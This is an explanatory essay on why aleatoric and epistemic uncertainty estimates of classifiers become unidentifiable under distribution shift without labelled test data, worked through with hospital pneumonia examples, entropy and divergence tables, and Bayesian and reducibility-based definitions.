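# Why uncertainty estimates become unreliable when the test distribution cannot be observed

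## What are aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and distribution shift?

In machine learning, uncertainty quantification means giving each of a model's predictions a number that expresses how uncertain it is. A hospital that uses software to read chest X-rays would want this number for every patient, so that a radiologist can look again at the doubtful images. Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the words to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

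*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with an unfamiliar coin. Someone who has just received the coin does not know whether it is fair, which is epistemic uncertainty. A thousand flips would settle that almost completely, but the next flip would still be unpredictable, which is aleatoric uncertainty. More data may reduce only the first kind, so a hospital that knew which kind lay behind its doubtful predictions would also know whether collecting more cases was worth the money. However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant when a decision has to be made immediately.

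In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) consider a model used on cases unlike those it learned from, with no correctly labelled examples of the new cases to check against. They argue that epistemic uncertainty is impossible to quantify in this situation, where estimates would be most useful, and that aleatoric uncertainty becomes hard to quantify as a result.

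### Classifiers, distributions and samples

A classifier takes the features of a case (the recorded facts about it) and returns one class from a fixed list. For a patient with a cough, the features might be age, temperature and an X-ray image, and the classes "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The label of a case is its true class, as somebody has established it. A probabilistic classifier computes the probability P(c | f) of each class c given the features f, then predicts the class with the highest probability.

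The Ghent papers focus on generative classifiers, which start from a joint distribution that assigns a probability P(c, f) to every combination of class c and features f. Dividing by P(f) gives the conditional probabilities, P(c | f) = P(c, f) / P(f).

The argument involves three joint distributions. The training data are assumed to come from the training distribution, P_train. The cases the model is used on come from the test distribution, P_test. The learned distribution, P_model, consists of the probabilities that the trained classifier assigns (Detavernier and De Bock write P_classif). P_train and P_test describe the world and can't be observed in full, but anyone with access to the software can read off P_model.

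People see only finite samples of the world. The training set is a collection of labelled cases from P_train. The test set is a second collection of labelled cases, on which developers measure how often the classifier is right, and in theory it comes from P_test. In practice, developers commonly split one body of data at random into a training set and a test set. Detavernier and De Bock do this with public datasets that lack a separate test set, using 60% for training and 40% for testing. Such a test set comes from the same source as the training set, so it gives information about P_test only if the place where the software is used resembles the place that supplied the data.

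### Chance and ignorance, relative to the test distribution

A classifier that had learned P_test exactly would still make mistakes, because two patients with the same features can have different diagnoses. Either the outcome is random, or the features contain too little information to tell the patients apart. Detavernier and De Bock call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric, and P_test(c | f) captures all of it.

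Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of features. A blood test might separate two patients whose X-rays look alike. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) explains that adding a feature separates the classes better, which reduces aleatoric uncertainty, but also scatters the same cases over a larger space with more empty regions, which increases epistemic uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters* notes that an observer who knew the coin's complete physical state could predict the landing better than chance, and that the two kinds of uncertainty are unambiguous only within a given model of the situation. The Ghent definition also fixes the distribution. It makes aleatoric uncertainty relative to P_test, so the same X-ray can have high aleatoric uncertainty in one hospital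 and low aleatoric uncertainty in another.

In the same papers, epistemic uncertainty is the fact that P_model may differ from P_test. Other researchers define it differently, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) finds no precise definition of either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. The Ghent definition is useful because it is concrete, since one can list what might make the two distributions differ.

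One source is the modelling assumptions. The naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that Detavernier and De Bock use in many of their experiments, treats the features as independent of one another given the class. Fever and a fast pulse tend to occur together even among patients with pneumonia, so a naive Bayes model counts some of the same evidence twice. Another source is the training set, which may be too small or unrepresentative. For example, a random draw of fifty patients can easily miss a rare form of the disease. Both sources make P_model differ from P_train. The remaining source is distribution shift, any difference between P_train and P_test, which would cause errors even if the classifier had learned P_train perfectly.

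The remedies also differ. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, count the gap between P_model and P_train as reducible because one could collect more data. This is right when the gap comes from a poor sample, but a false independence assumption requires a different model, however much data one collects. Under distribution shift, data from ten thousand more patients at the first hospital bring P_model closer to P_train but may leave it as far from P_test as before. Detavernier and De Bock hold that only labelled data from P_test can reduce the uncertainty due to shift.

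Fakour and colleagues report that some authors treat distribution shift as a third kind of uncertainty, "distributional" uncertainty, rather than as part of epistemic uncertainty. In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) assumed for simplicity that training and test data came from the same distribution, which left only the modelling assumptions and the finite sample as sources of epistemic uncertainty. They wrote that even then, estimating either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty was extremely challenging.

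### Entropy and calibration

To turn P(c | f) into a single number for doubt, researchers often use Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H(f) = − Σ P(c | f) · log₂ P(c | f),

where the sum runs over the classes. With the logarithm in base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. If a patient has pneumonia with probability 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. At 0.9 against 0.1 it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, and at 1 against 0 it is zero. More classes allow for more doubt: four equally likely diagnoses give 2 bits.

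The formula gives the aleatoric uncertainty of the case when applied to P_test(c | f). Since nobody has P_test, practitioners use P_model(c | f) instead and treat the result as an estimate. If a model assigns 0.9 to pneumonia, the estimate is 0.47 bits whether the true probability at that hospital is 0.9 or 0.5.

A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. In an example from *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), eight in ten of the eye scans that a calibrated classifier gives an 80% probability of disease come from diseased eyes. Calibration depends on both the model and the population, so a model can be well calibrated in one hospital and badly calibrated in the next.

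### Distribution shift

We can write the joint distribution P(c, f) of a class c and features f as P(f) · P(c | f), the frequency of the features times the probability of the class given the features, or as P(c) · P(f | c), the frequency of the class times the distribution of the features within it. The common types of shift correspond to changes in one of these factors. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes them with clinical examples. A classifier moved from one hospital to another can be affected by all of them.

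Under **covariate shift**, P(f) changes but P(c | f) stays the same. For example, the second hospital might see older patients, but a patient of a given age with given findings is as likely to be ill there as in the first.

Under **label shift**, P(c) changes and P(f | c) stays the same. Pneumonia is rarer in the second hospital but looks the same on an X-ray. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this assumption as reasonable when the class causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms.

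Under **concept shift**, P(c | f) changes. The second hospital has adopted a newer definition of sepsis, so a patient with the same measurements counts as septic at one hospital but not the other. Butler and colleagues mention a real case, the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction.

Label shift and concept shift are easy to confuse, because label shift normally changes P(c | f) too. If pneumonia becomes much rarer but looks the same, a given shadow on the lung is less likely to mean pneumonia. This change can be calculated with Bayes' rule from the old and new frequencies of the disease, whereas a concept shift in general cannot. Terminology also varies between papers. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for any change in P(c | f), which Butler and colleagues would call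 concept shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists "prior probability shift" and "prevalence shift" as other names for label shift.

Data from real hospitals usually show several types of shift at once, and Butler and colleagues call such joint shifts "more common than not" in healthcare. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The patients' mean age was 63 at Mount Sinai Hospital, 47 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 50 in the Indiana University network. The share of X-rays with pneumonia was 34.2%, 1.2% and 1.0%, respectively. Curators in Indiana assigned labels by hand, the NIH used a rule-based text-analysis system, and for Mount Sinai the researchers labelled 405 radiology reports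 and trained a program to infer the rest. Because the labelling methods differed, "pneumonia" may not have meant quite the same thing in the three collections.

Zech and colleagues measured the classifiers' area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained at Mount Sinai reached 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on images from the NIH. Performance was significantly worse on images from outside hospitals in three of five such comparisons. The predicted probabilities degraded far more than the ranking. A calibration slope of 1 means that observed frequencies rise in step with predicted ones, and the slopes ranged from 0.047 to 10.4 across the hospital systems.

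Distribution shift harms some classifiers much more than others. *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection challenge* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 81% of algorithms did worse on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.1 or more in AUC. Yet the model tested in the paper, which looks for blood clots in the lungs, reached an AUC of 0.94 on 1,038 patients in Dresden. (AUC measures only ranking, so this result doesn't show whether the model's probabilities were right there.) In contrast, a skin cancer classifier in *NeuroPlast*, trained on images from Vienna, detected 45.2% of melanomas in the Vienna data but only 18.6% in images from Barcelona. A hospital cannot tell which kind of result to expect until someone has tested the classifier on its patients.

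### What it means that the test distribution is unobservable

How much a hospital can check depends on the data it has from P_test, and "unobservable" can describe more than one situation.

There may be no test data at all, as when a developer finishes a model before knowing where customers will install it. The developer's beliefs about P_test then rest on outside knowledge, for instance that the buyers use other scanners.

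Developers may have test inputs without labels. For example, the second hospital may have run a month of X-rays through the software before anyone has established which patients had pneumonia. Such data are often easy to collect, though Butler and colleagues note that privacy rules can keep developers from using them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine its value. Unlabelled inputs identify P_test(f), the distribution of the features, but they do not by themselves identify P_test(c | f), which both kinds of uncertainty in the Ghent sense depend on.

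Or there may be labelled test data, which are cases from the second hospital with their true classes. Unlimited labelled data would identify all of P_test. In practice there are few labelled cases, because each label takes somebody's time and, for some diseases, a biopsy.

Detavernier and De Bock limit their claim to cases where no labelled data from P_test is available. A hospital that has not yet switched the software on is one such case, and so is a hospital with a full archive of scans without diagnoses.

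## Why can neither uncertainty be estimated without labelled test data?

Detavernier and De Bock consider a perfect scenario in which P_model equals P_train exactly, so the model has nothing left to learn from its training data. If a second hospital then installs the model, the distance between P_model and P_test is the distance between P_train and P_test. That distance depends on the second hospital, and the training data contain nothing about it. Epistemic uncertainty in the Ghent sense is therefore unknown even for a model that describes its own hospital without error. Aleatoric uncertainty is also unknown, because nobody can tell how much of P_model's uncertainty about each patient is present in P_test.

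### The steps of the argument

Detavernier and De Bock give the argument in a few sentences, first in March 2025 and again in March 2026. Written out in full, with the steps they leave unstated, it runs as follows:

1. The aleatoric uncertainty about a case with features f is the uncertainty in P_test(c | f). Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between P_model and P_test.
2. A developer without labelled test data has at most the model, labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs.
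3. Training data are informative about P_train, and unlabelled test inputs about P_test(f). Neither is informative about P_test(c | f) unless something links it to P_train(c | f).
4. The developer knows of no such link, because the distribution may have shifted in any way.
5. Therefore the developer cannot determine how far P_model is from P_test, even if P_model equals P_train.
6. An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty has to use P_model(c | f) in place of the unknown P_test(c | f), so its error depends on the same unknown difference.
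7. Therefore the developer can determine neither the epistemic nor the aleatoric uncertainty.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the developer knows of no link between the two hospitals. Suppose the developer knew that only covariate shift had occurred, meaning that patients with the same features had the same chance of illness at both hospitals. A model that had learned P_train perfectly would then give the right class probabilities at the second hospital too, at least for every combination of features that occurs at the first. Detavernier and De Bock don't discuss this case. They write that we can never know how big the difference between P_test and P_train is, which is true if nothing restricts the shift.

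Many Bayesians would reject this definition of epistemic uncertainty, because they use the term for a model's subjective uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) warns against confusing that uncertainty with how well the model performs.

### Three hospitals with the same data

Suppose the feature f is a note in the record that the X-ray came from a portable machine. In the first hospital, 10% of patients have this note and 20% of all patients have pneumonia. Nurses there take the portable machine to patients too ill to walk, so 90% of the patients with the note have pneumonia. The model has learned this rate exactly, so P_model(sick | f) is 0.9 and the entropy of the prediction is 0.469 bits.

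The second hospital also uses a portable machine for 10% of its patients. It may follow the same practice, in which case P_test(sick | f) is 0.9 there too. It may also take the machine to patients recovering from hip operations, which could lower the probability to 0.5. Or it may use the machine only for routine checks after surgery, on patients who don't have pneumonia.

Log loss gives a common scale for comparing the model with each hospital. It is the penalty −log₂ P_model(c | f) for the class c that turns out to be true. Here the model pays 0.152 bits for every sick patient with the note and 3.322 bits for every healthy one. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, show how the expected penalty splits into two parts:

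expected log loss = H(P_test) + D(P_test ‖ P_model),

where both distributions are those of the class given f. H is the entropy, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P_test(c | f) · log₂ [P_test(c | f) / P_model(c | f)]. Even someone who knew P_test would have to pay the entropy, so Kotelevskii and Panov treat it as the aleatoric part. The divergence is the extra cost of using the wrong probabilities. It is zero only when the model is right, and they treat it as the epistemic part. The divergence is one way to put a number on what Detavernier and De Bock call the difference between P_model and P_test.

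If half of the patients with the note are sick, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), which is −0.424 + 1.161 = 0.737 bits. The same calculation for the other two hospitals gives the rest of the table.

| P_test(sick given f) | Entropy that the model reports | True aleatoric entropy | Divergence of P_model from P_test | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
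| 0.5 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.737 | 1.737 |
| 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 3.322 | 3.322 |

The developer has the same evidence in all three cases. The training data come from the first hospital. A held-out test set from that hospital would confirm the figure of 0.9, and unlabelled X-rays from the second hospital would show that 10% came from a portable machine. The developer could not work out which row of the table is correct, however much of this data they collected.

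In the first row, the model is excellent and its reported entropy is right. In the second row, the reported entropy is less than half the true value. In the third row, the outcome is perfectly predictable, so all of the reported uncertainty is spurious, and the model's prediction of "sick" is wrong for every patient with the note. Without labelled test data, a developer can't tell which row applies, and so doesn't know whether to raise the model's estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

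A hospital's total number of pneumonia cases may not reveal the change. If only the patients with the note differ, the share of sick patients falls from 20% to 16% in the second row and 11% in the third. But the patients without the note may differ as well. In the first hospital, 12.2% of them are sick. If that figure were 16.7% in the second row and 22.2% in the third, every hospital in the table would have exactly 20% sick patients.

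Detavernier and De Bock wrote in 2025 that nobody can reliably quantify aleatoric uncertainty without quantifying epistemic uncertainty. In the example, quantifying epistemic uncertainty would not be enough, if that means finding the size of the gap. If the developer knew that the divergence was 0.103 bits, the true probability of illness could still be 0.77, with an aleatoric entropy of 0.78 bits, or 0.99, with an entropy of 0.08 bits. The developer needs P_test(c | f) itself, which is enough to calculate both uncertainties.

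Kotelevskii and Panov acknowledge that their formulas need a distribution that is typically unknown. They fit many models that are plausible given the training data and use these in place of the unknown distribution. This doesn't help in the perfect scenario, because with unlimited data from the first hospital, all plausible models would assign 0.9, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty would be zero in every row.

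A doctor would not consider the three hospitals in the example equally likely. Someone who knew how the second hospital used its portable machine could rule out at least one of them, and doing so is often sensible. But this relies on the doctor's knowledge, because the data could not rule one out. That knowledge also has to be about the second hospital in particular. Zech and colleagues found large errors in predicted probabilities across hospital systems, so a general belief that hospitals resemble one another would be a poor reason to trust the figure of 0.9.

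### Sampling error and selection bias

Real models do not learn P_train perfectly, and Detavernier and De Bock add that there is typically no way of knowing how representative the training set is of P_train. Whether they are right depends on how the patients got into the training set.

Suppose the training patients are a random sample from the first hospital. Ten of them have the note, and nine of those ten are sick. The standard exact method for proportions gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.55 to 1 for the true probability of illness. We can't tell whether this particular interval contains the true probability, but the method guarantees that at least 95% of random samples produce an interval that does, whatever the true probability is.

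The guarantee is informative only if the sample is large enough. With ten patients, the interval allows an aleatoric entropy from almost 0 to 0.99 bits, nearly the whole range for two classes. If 90 of 100 patients are sick, the interval for the proportion who are sick narrows to between 0.82 and 0.95. If 900 of 1,000 are sick, it narrows to between 0.88 and 0.92. The claim that there is no way of knowing is therefore too strong for random samples. They give a probabilistic answer, which becomes more precise with more patients.

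Selection bias is a much worse problem. Suppose that only half of the first hospital's patients with the note are really sick. The archive keeps only patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by a follow-up test, which every sick patient gets but only one in nine healthy patients does. Out of 90 sick and 90 healthy patients, the archive keeps 90 sick and 10 healthy ones. A developer who takes the archive for a random sample will calculate an interval from 0.82 to 0.95, far above the true value of 0.5. Ten times as many records would narrow the interval to between 0.88 and 0.92, which still excludes the true value.

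The odds of sickness in the archive are the true odds multiplied by how many times as likely a sick patient is as a healthy one to enter it. Here the true odds are 1 to 1 and the multiplier is nine, so the archive shows odds of 9 to 1. A developer who knows the multiplier can divide by nine to recover the true odds. But if the developer knows nothing about the multiplier, any true probability of sickness strictly between 0 and 1 could have produced an archive in which 90% are sick.

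*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same distinction using the physicists' terms "statistical" and "systematic". Variability from a finite sample is statistical and vanishes as the sample grows without limit. Uncertainty from a change of domain is systematic, because more data from the original domain do not remove it.

Detavernier and De Bock seem to have sampling error in mind. Describing their experiments in 2026, they explain that a training set always has some variability because it is a sample, and that a larger training set is less prone to this. Their argument then doesn't need to treat selection bias separately. If the archive systematically leaves out healthy patients, its records are still a fair sample of archived patients. The model learns from the distribution of archived patients, which is P_train. Any difference between P_train and the distribution of patients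 the model will be used on is distribution shift, even if the model is used only in the hospital that keeps the archive. The example of the three hospitals applies unchanged.

Unrepresentative training data therefore add less to the argument than they first appear to. Data can be unrepresentative because of sampling error, which statisticians can put a probability on, or because of unknown selection, which is another case of shift. This still matters in practice, because a developer often cannot tell which of the two problems a dataset has. For example, nothing in an archive of hospital records shows whether they are a random sample or a selected one.

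### Hard, not identifiable, or impossible to bound

The Ghent papers vary in how strongly they state the conclusion. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) call it "very difficult" to assess how far the model is from P_test. In 2026, they call the whole task "extremely challenging". They then say that quantifying epistemic uncertainty without labelled test data is "impossible", which makes it "difficult" to quantify aleatoric uncertainty. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026) is more cautious, stating that properly quantifying epistemic uncertainty is "rarely feasible" from the training data alone, and that "aside from specific situations" some aspects of it are inaccessible in practice.

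"Hard to estimate", "not identifiable" and "impossible to bound" are different claims. A quantity is only hard to estimate when enough data would determine it, but nobody has that much. It is not identifiable when even unlimited data would not determine it. It is impossible to bound when we cannot even say that it lies below some number.

Neither uncertainty is identifiable if the shift is unrestricted. A quantity is not identifiable if it can differ between two worlds that produce identical data, and the example of the three hospitals shows this for both the aleatoric entropy and the divergence. Learning theorists have proved similar results in far more general settings. "Extremely challenging" is therefore too weak a description for distribution shift, since it suggests that a cleverer method might succeed. It is also odd to call one task impossible and the other only difficult, because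 both quantities depend on the same unknown probability and are equally undetermined in the example.

The claim that the uncertainties are impossible even to bound would go too far. With two classes, aleatoric entropy always lies between 0 and 1 bit. The divergence also has a ceiling, which anyone can calculate from the model alone. At a predicted probability of 0.9 the worst hospital is the one where every patient with the note is healthy, so the divergence can't exceed 3.322 bits. For a prediction of 0.5 the ceiling is 1 bit, and for a prediction of 0.99 it is 6.644 bits, so the possible damage grows with the model's confidence. (If the model assigns zero probability to a class, there is no ceiling.)

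These bounds are true but nearly useless. They follow from the definitions and would hold even if the developer had no training data. Every value between the limits remains possible, so the second hospital could conclude only that the prediction's uncertainty lies somewhere between none and total.

Tighter bounds require an assumption about how far the distribution may have shifted. Suppose a committee of radiologists guarantees that the probability of illness in the second hospital is within 0.1 of the model's figure, so between 0.8 and 1. The aleatoric entropy is then at most 0.722 bits, and the divergence at most 0.152 bits. *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) contains a general theorem of this sort, which bounds a learner's epistemic error under distribution shift using terms that include the scarcity of data, the restrictions of the model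 and the extent of the shift. The theorem is useful to someone who already knows roughly how large the shift is. A developer who doesn't know this has to get the number from somewhere else. Unlabelled X-rays with the same share of portable images in all three hospitals could not show that the radiologists' guarantee was wrong.

For the same reason, Detavernier and De Bock overstate their case when they write that only labelled data from P_test can reduce the uncertainty due to shift. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* lists new data, recalibration and explicit domain knowledge as ways to resolve it, and domain knowledge can replace labels when there are good grounds for it. The defensible version of the Ghent claim is that neither uncertainty is identifiable without either labelled test data or a justified assumption that links the two distributions. Lassance and De Bock allow for "specific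 situations", which leaves room for this condition, though they don't spell it out. None of this affects robustness quantification, which concerns how different P_model and P_test "can be" rather than how different they "are", as De Bock put it in a talk.

### The complaint without distribution shift

Detavernier and De Bock made a similar complaint in December 2025, in the paper that assumes no shift. They assume that a single distribution, P_data, lies behind both datasets, but they will never know P_data or whether the datasets represent it. Any estimate of aleatoric uncertainty therefore has to rely on a learned distribution that is most likely wrong. Estimating how wrong it is would be "obviously very hard since we don't know" P_data.

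As it stands, this reasoning would imply that no unknown quantity can be estimated. Yet nobody knows the exact average height of Belgian adults, and a random sample of a few thousand still gives a good estimate with a known margin of error. In the December setting, labelled data from the right distribution exist, and enough of them would determine P_data(c | f) for every combination of features that occurs, so both uncertainties are identifiable. The three hospitals are no longer a counterexample, since labelled patients from P_data would soon show whether a probability is 0.9 or 0.5.

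The remaining difficulty is practical, but very large. One of the Ghent datasets describes 649 students by 29 features each. If every feature had only two values, there would be about 537 million possible combinations. Nearly every student would then have a unique combination, and nobody can estimate a probability from a single student. The model has to use information from similar students, and the assumption it relies on to do so, such as independence in naive Bayes, may be false.

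*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) explains how such errors corrupt the division of uncertainty into aleatoric (chance) and epistemic (ignorance). It studies methods that express epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among several plausible models. Disagreement reveals variance, which is how much the answer would change with another sample or training run, but not bias, which is an error that all the models share. Because these methods never compare the models with the true distribution, they count the shared error as aleatoric uncertainty instead of epistemic.

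A model that predicts a number can also learn how noisy that number is. If the true noise has a variance of 0.01 but the model's predictions are off by 0.3, the variance that fits the data best is 0.01 + 0.3², or 0.10. This estimate is ten times the true noise variance because it includes the model's own error.

Jiménez and colleagues show this with artificial data, for which they know the true curve and noise. The left part of the curve has almost no noise but oscillates quickly, so it is hard to learn. The right part is smooth and noisy. They train an ensemble, a set of neural networks whose predictions they compare. In the left part, the networks systematically miss the curve, partly because of regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty there is far above the true noise, while the estimated epistemic uncertainty remains low.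 Someone using these estimates to decide where to collect more data would skip the left part, where more data would help most.

This is good evidence for the December complaint because no shift is involved, but it supports nothing stronger than the word "hard". Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a complete representation of epistemic uncertainty is "fundamentally unattainable", which is reasonable for methods that only compare models with one another. But the curve they used is learnable, and the shared error would shrink with more data and less regularisation.

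Held-out labelled data do not quickly solve the problem either. Suppose a model assigns a 0.9 probability of illness to each of a thousand held-out patients, who all have different combinations of features. Nine hundred turn out to be sick, so the average log loss is 0.469 bits. That loss is entirely aleatoric if each patient really had a 90% chance of being sick, and entirely epistemic if the features determine every diagnosis and the model has failed to learn how. The labels are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires patients who share the same features or an assumption about how similar patients relate.

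## Does the argument depend on how epistemic uncertainty is defined?

Detavernier and De Bock define epistemic uncertainty as the gap between P_model and P_test, but others define it differently. In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) list four schools of thought about epistemic uncertainty and find that popular definitions directly contradict each other. If the argument held only for Detavernier and De Bock's definition, a developer could avoid its conclusion by choosing another one.

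The three most relevant definitions treat epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the model and the truth, as a state of belief, or as the part of the uncertainty that more data would remove. In easy cases they agree. For example, Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half. The word has only one of these meanings, so the guess diverges from the truth by one bit. This belief also contains one bit of uncertainty, all due to ignorance, and a dictionary would remove that whole bit. Under distribution shift, however, the three definitions can give three different values.

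The argument needs no change if epistemic uncertainty is defined as a gap, because the gap depends on the model and the second hospital, not on anyone's beliefs. The argument needs more work under the other two definitions.

### The Bayesian objection

For a Bayesian, uncertainty is a property of someone's beliefs, and people can examine their beliefs without examining the world. A card player can work out, without turning over the top card of a shuffled deck, that her uncertainty about its colour is exactly one bit. Similarly, a developer could calculate the epistemic uncertainty about patients at the second hospital without any labels from there. On this view, Detavernier and De Bock have confused uncertainty with error, which the developer can't know.

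In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty in terms of a decision. Someone has to choose an action, such as announcing a probability, and her loss will depend on what turns out to be true. She has beliefs about the possible outcomes, which in Bayesian practice come from updating a prior on the data. She picks the action with the lowest expected loss under those beliefs. That expected loss is her uncertainty, and calculating it does not involve P_test. It is the variance of her beliefs if the loss is squared error, and their entropy if it is log loss.

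The weak point is the prior, because nobody knows how often hospitals differ in the way they use a portable X-ray machine, whereas everyone knows that half the cards in a deck are red. In the hospital example, patients with a note about the portable machine have pneumonia with probability 0.9 at the first hospital, and with probability 0.9, 0.5 or 0 at the second. Suppose two developers agree that these are the only possibilities. One expects hospitals to be alike and gives the three cases prior probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The other doubts this and gives each case one third.

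Each developer averages the three probabilities of illness with their own weights and takes the entropy of the result as the total uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the weighted average of the entropies in the three cases, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

| | Trusting prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of illness | 0.835 | 0.467 |
| Total uncertainty (bits) | 0.646 | 0.997 |
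| Aleatoric part | 0.472 | 0.490 |
| Epistemic part | 0.174 | 0.507 |
| Real gap if P_test(sick given f) is 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.611 |
| Real gap if it is 0.5 | 0.430 | 0.003 |
| Real gap if it is 0 | 2.599 | 0.907 |

Both developers have calculated correctly, but the sceptic's epistemic uncertainty is almost three times as large. They would also give different diagnoses, since one probability is above one half and the other is below. With other weights on the same three cases, the epistemic uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 0.763 bits.

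Training data from a million more patients at the first hospital would not change any number in the table or bring the developers closer to agreement. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each case by the probability of the data if that case were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. The training data and the unlabelled X-rays are equally probable in all three cases, so each case keeps its prior probability.

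The last three rows show that the epistemic part is the average of the three real gaps, weighted by the prior. This Bayesian number is therefore a forecast of the quantity that Detavernier and De Bock say nobody can know, with the developer's averaged prediction in place of P_model. The trusting developer forecasts a gap of 0.174 bits, but the real gap is fifteen times that if the second hospital uses its machine only for routine checks on patients without pneumonia.

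Bickford Smith and colleagues write that acting optimally on one's beliefs does not show how well those beliefs match reality, and that a subjective model's uncertainty estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate in general. They conclude that users need to check a model against something outside it before trusting it. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about Bayesian neural networks in *JUCAL*. These networks would be calibrated in a Bayesian sense if the true prior were known, but in practice the prior is often unknown or wrong. They add that even the common expectation of high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data depends on prior assumptions, since someone who knows that the relationship is linear may be able to extrapolate with confidence.

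A Bayesian can answer that evidence supports some priors. Suppose the developer has installed the software in a hundred hospitals, and labelled cases showed that ninety of them used the portable machine the way the first hospital does. A prior of 0.90 is then reasonable for the next hospital, provided it resembles the earlier ones. This is a good way to set a prior, but it requires labelled data from many hospitals and an assumption that links them to the new one, and a developer with data from one hospital has neither.

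If epistemic uncertainty is a state of belief, it can be quantified without labelled test data, so the Ghent claim is wrong as worded. But this is little help to a hospital that wants to know which predictions to trust, because the estimate depends on a prior that can't be checked against the available data.

### Uncertainty that more training data cannot remove

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of uncertainty. Kendall and Gal, in a 2017 paper on computer vision, called it "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Hüllermeier and Waegeman also describe it as reducible, but ask what "reducible" means. The obvious answer is that the uncertainty can be reduced by giving the learner more training data while everything else, including the joint distribution, stays fixed.

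On that reading, uncertainty due to shift isn't epistemic, because data from the first hospital never remove it. It can't all be aleatoric either, because in the hospital where no patient with the note has pneumonia, the diagnosis involves no chance.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) states this difficulty as a theorem. In its setup, a single fair coin toss determines J, which is 0 or 1 and is hidden from the learner. Each case has either X = 0 or X = 1. If X = 0, a fresh coin toss, independent of J, decides the label for that case. If X = 1, the label is J. All the training data have X = 0, and the learner has to predict the label of a case with X = 1.

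The training labels look like random coin tosses whether J is 0 or 1, so they give no information about J. The learner should still give each value of J a probability of one half however many labels it sees, which makes its total uncertainty about the new case's label one bit. Someone who knew J would know the label for certain, so none of this uncertainty is aleatoric. The whole bit is epistemic by the usual Bayesian measure, which the two developers used.

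Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more training data would remove. A billion more cases with X = 0 would remove none of the bit, so by this definition none of it is epistemic. If aleatoric and epistemic are the only two categories, the bit must be aleatoric, even though someone who knew J would have no uncertainty left. The definition therefore contradicts the usual measure. However, a single labelled case with X = 1 would reveal J and remove the whole bit.

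Young concludes that it makes no sense to call an uncertainty reducible without saying how more data would be acquired. This gives three categories. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows J. "Sample-reducible" epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data of the usual kind. "Mechanism-reducible" epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source.

Uncertainty due to shift fits the mechanism-reducible category. Let X be the hospital where a patient with the note is treated, and let J be how the second hospital uses its portable machine. All the training data come from the first hospital, and J affects only patients at the second. Detavernier and De Bock can therefore consistently call uncertainty due to shift epistemic while denying that more training data would reduce it.

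The theorem would matter less if it held only when the learner had seen no cases with X = 1. Young also analyses a noisy version, in which such cases have the label J only 90% of the time. The aleatoric part is then 0.469 bits and the epistemic part 0.531. By Young's bound, ten labelled cases with X = 1 reduce the average epistemic part to below 0.01 bits. But if the learner can't seek out such cases and only one in 10,000 training cases has X = 1, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains on average after 7,800 training cases. A training set of that size contains fewer than one case with X = 1 on average, and nearly half of such sets contain none. The number of relevant patients in a hospital's archive therefore matters much more than the archive's size.

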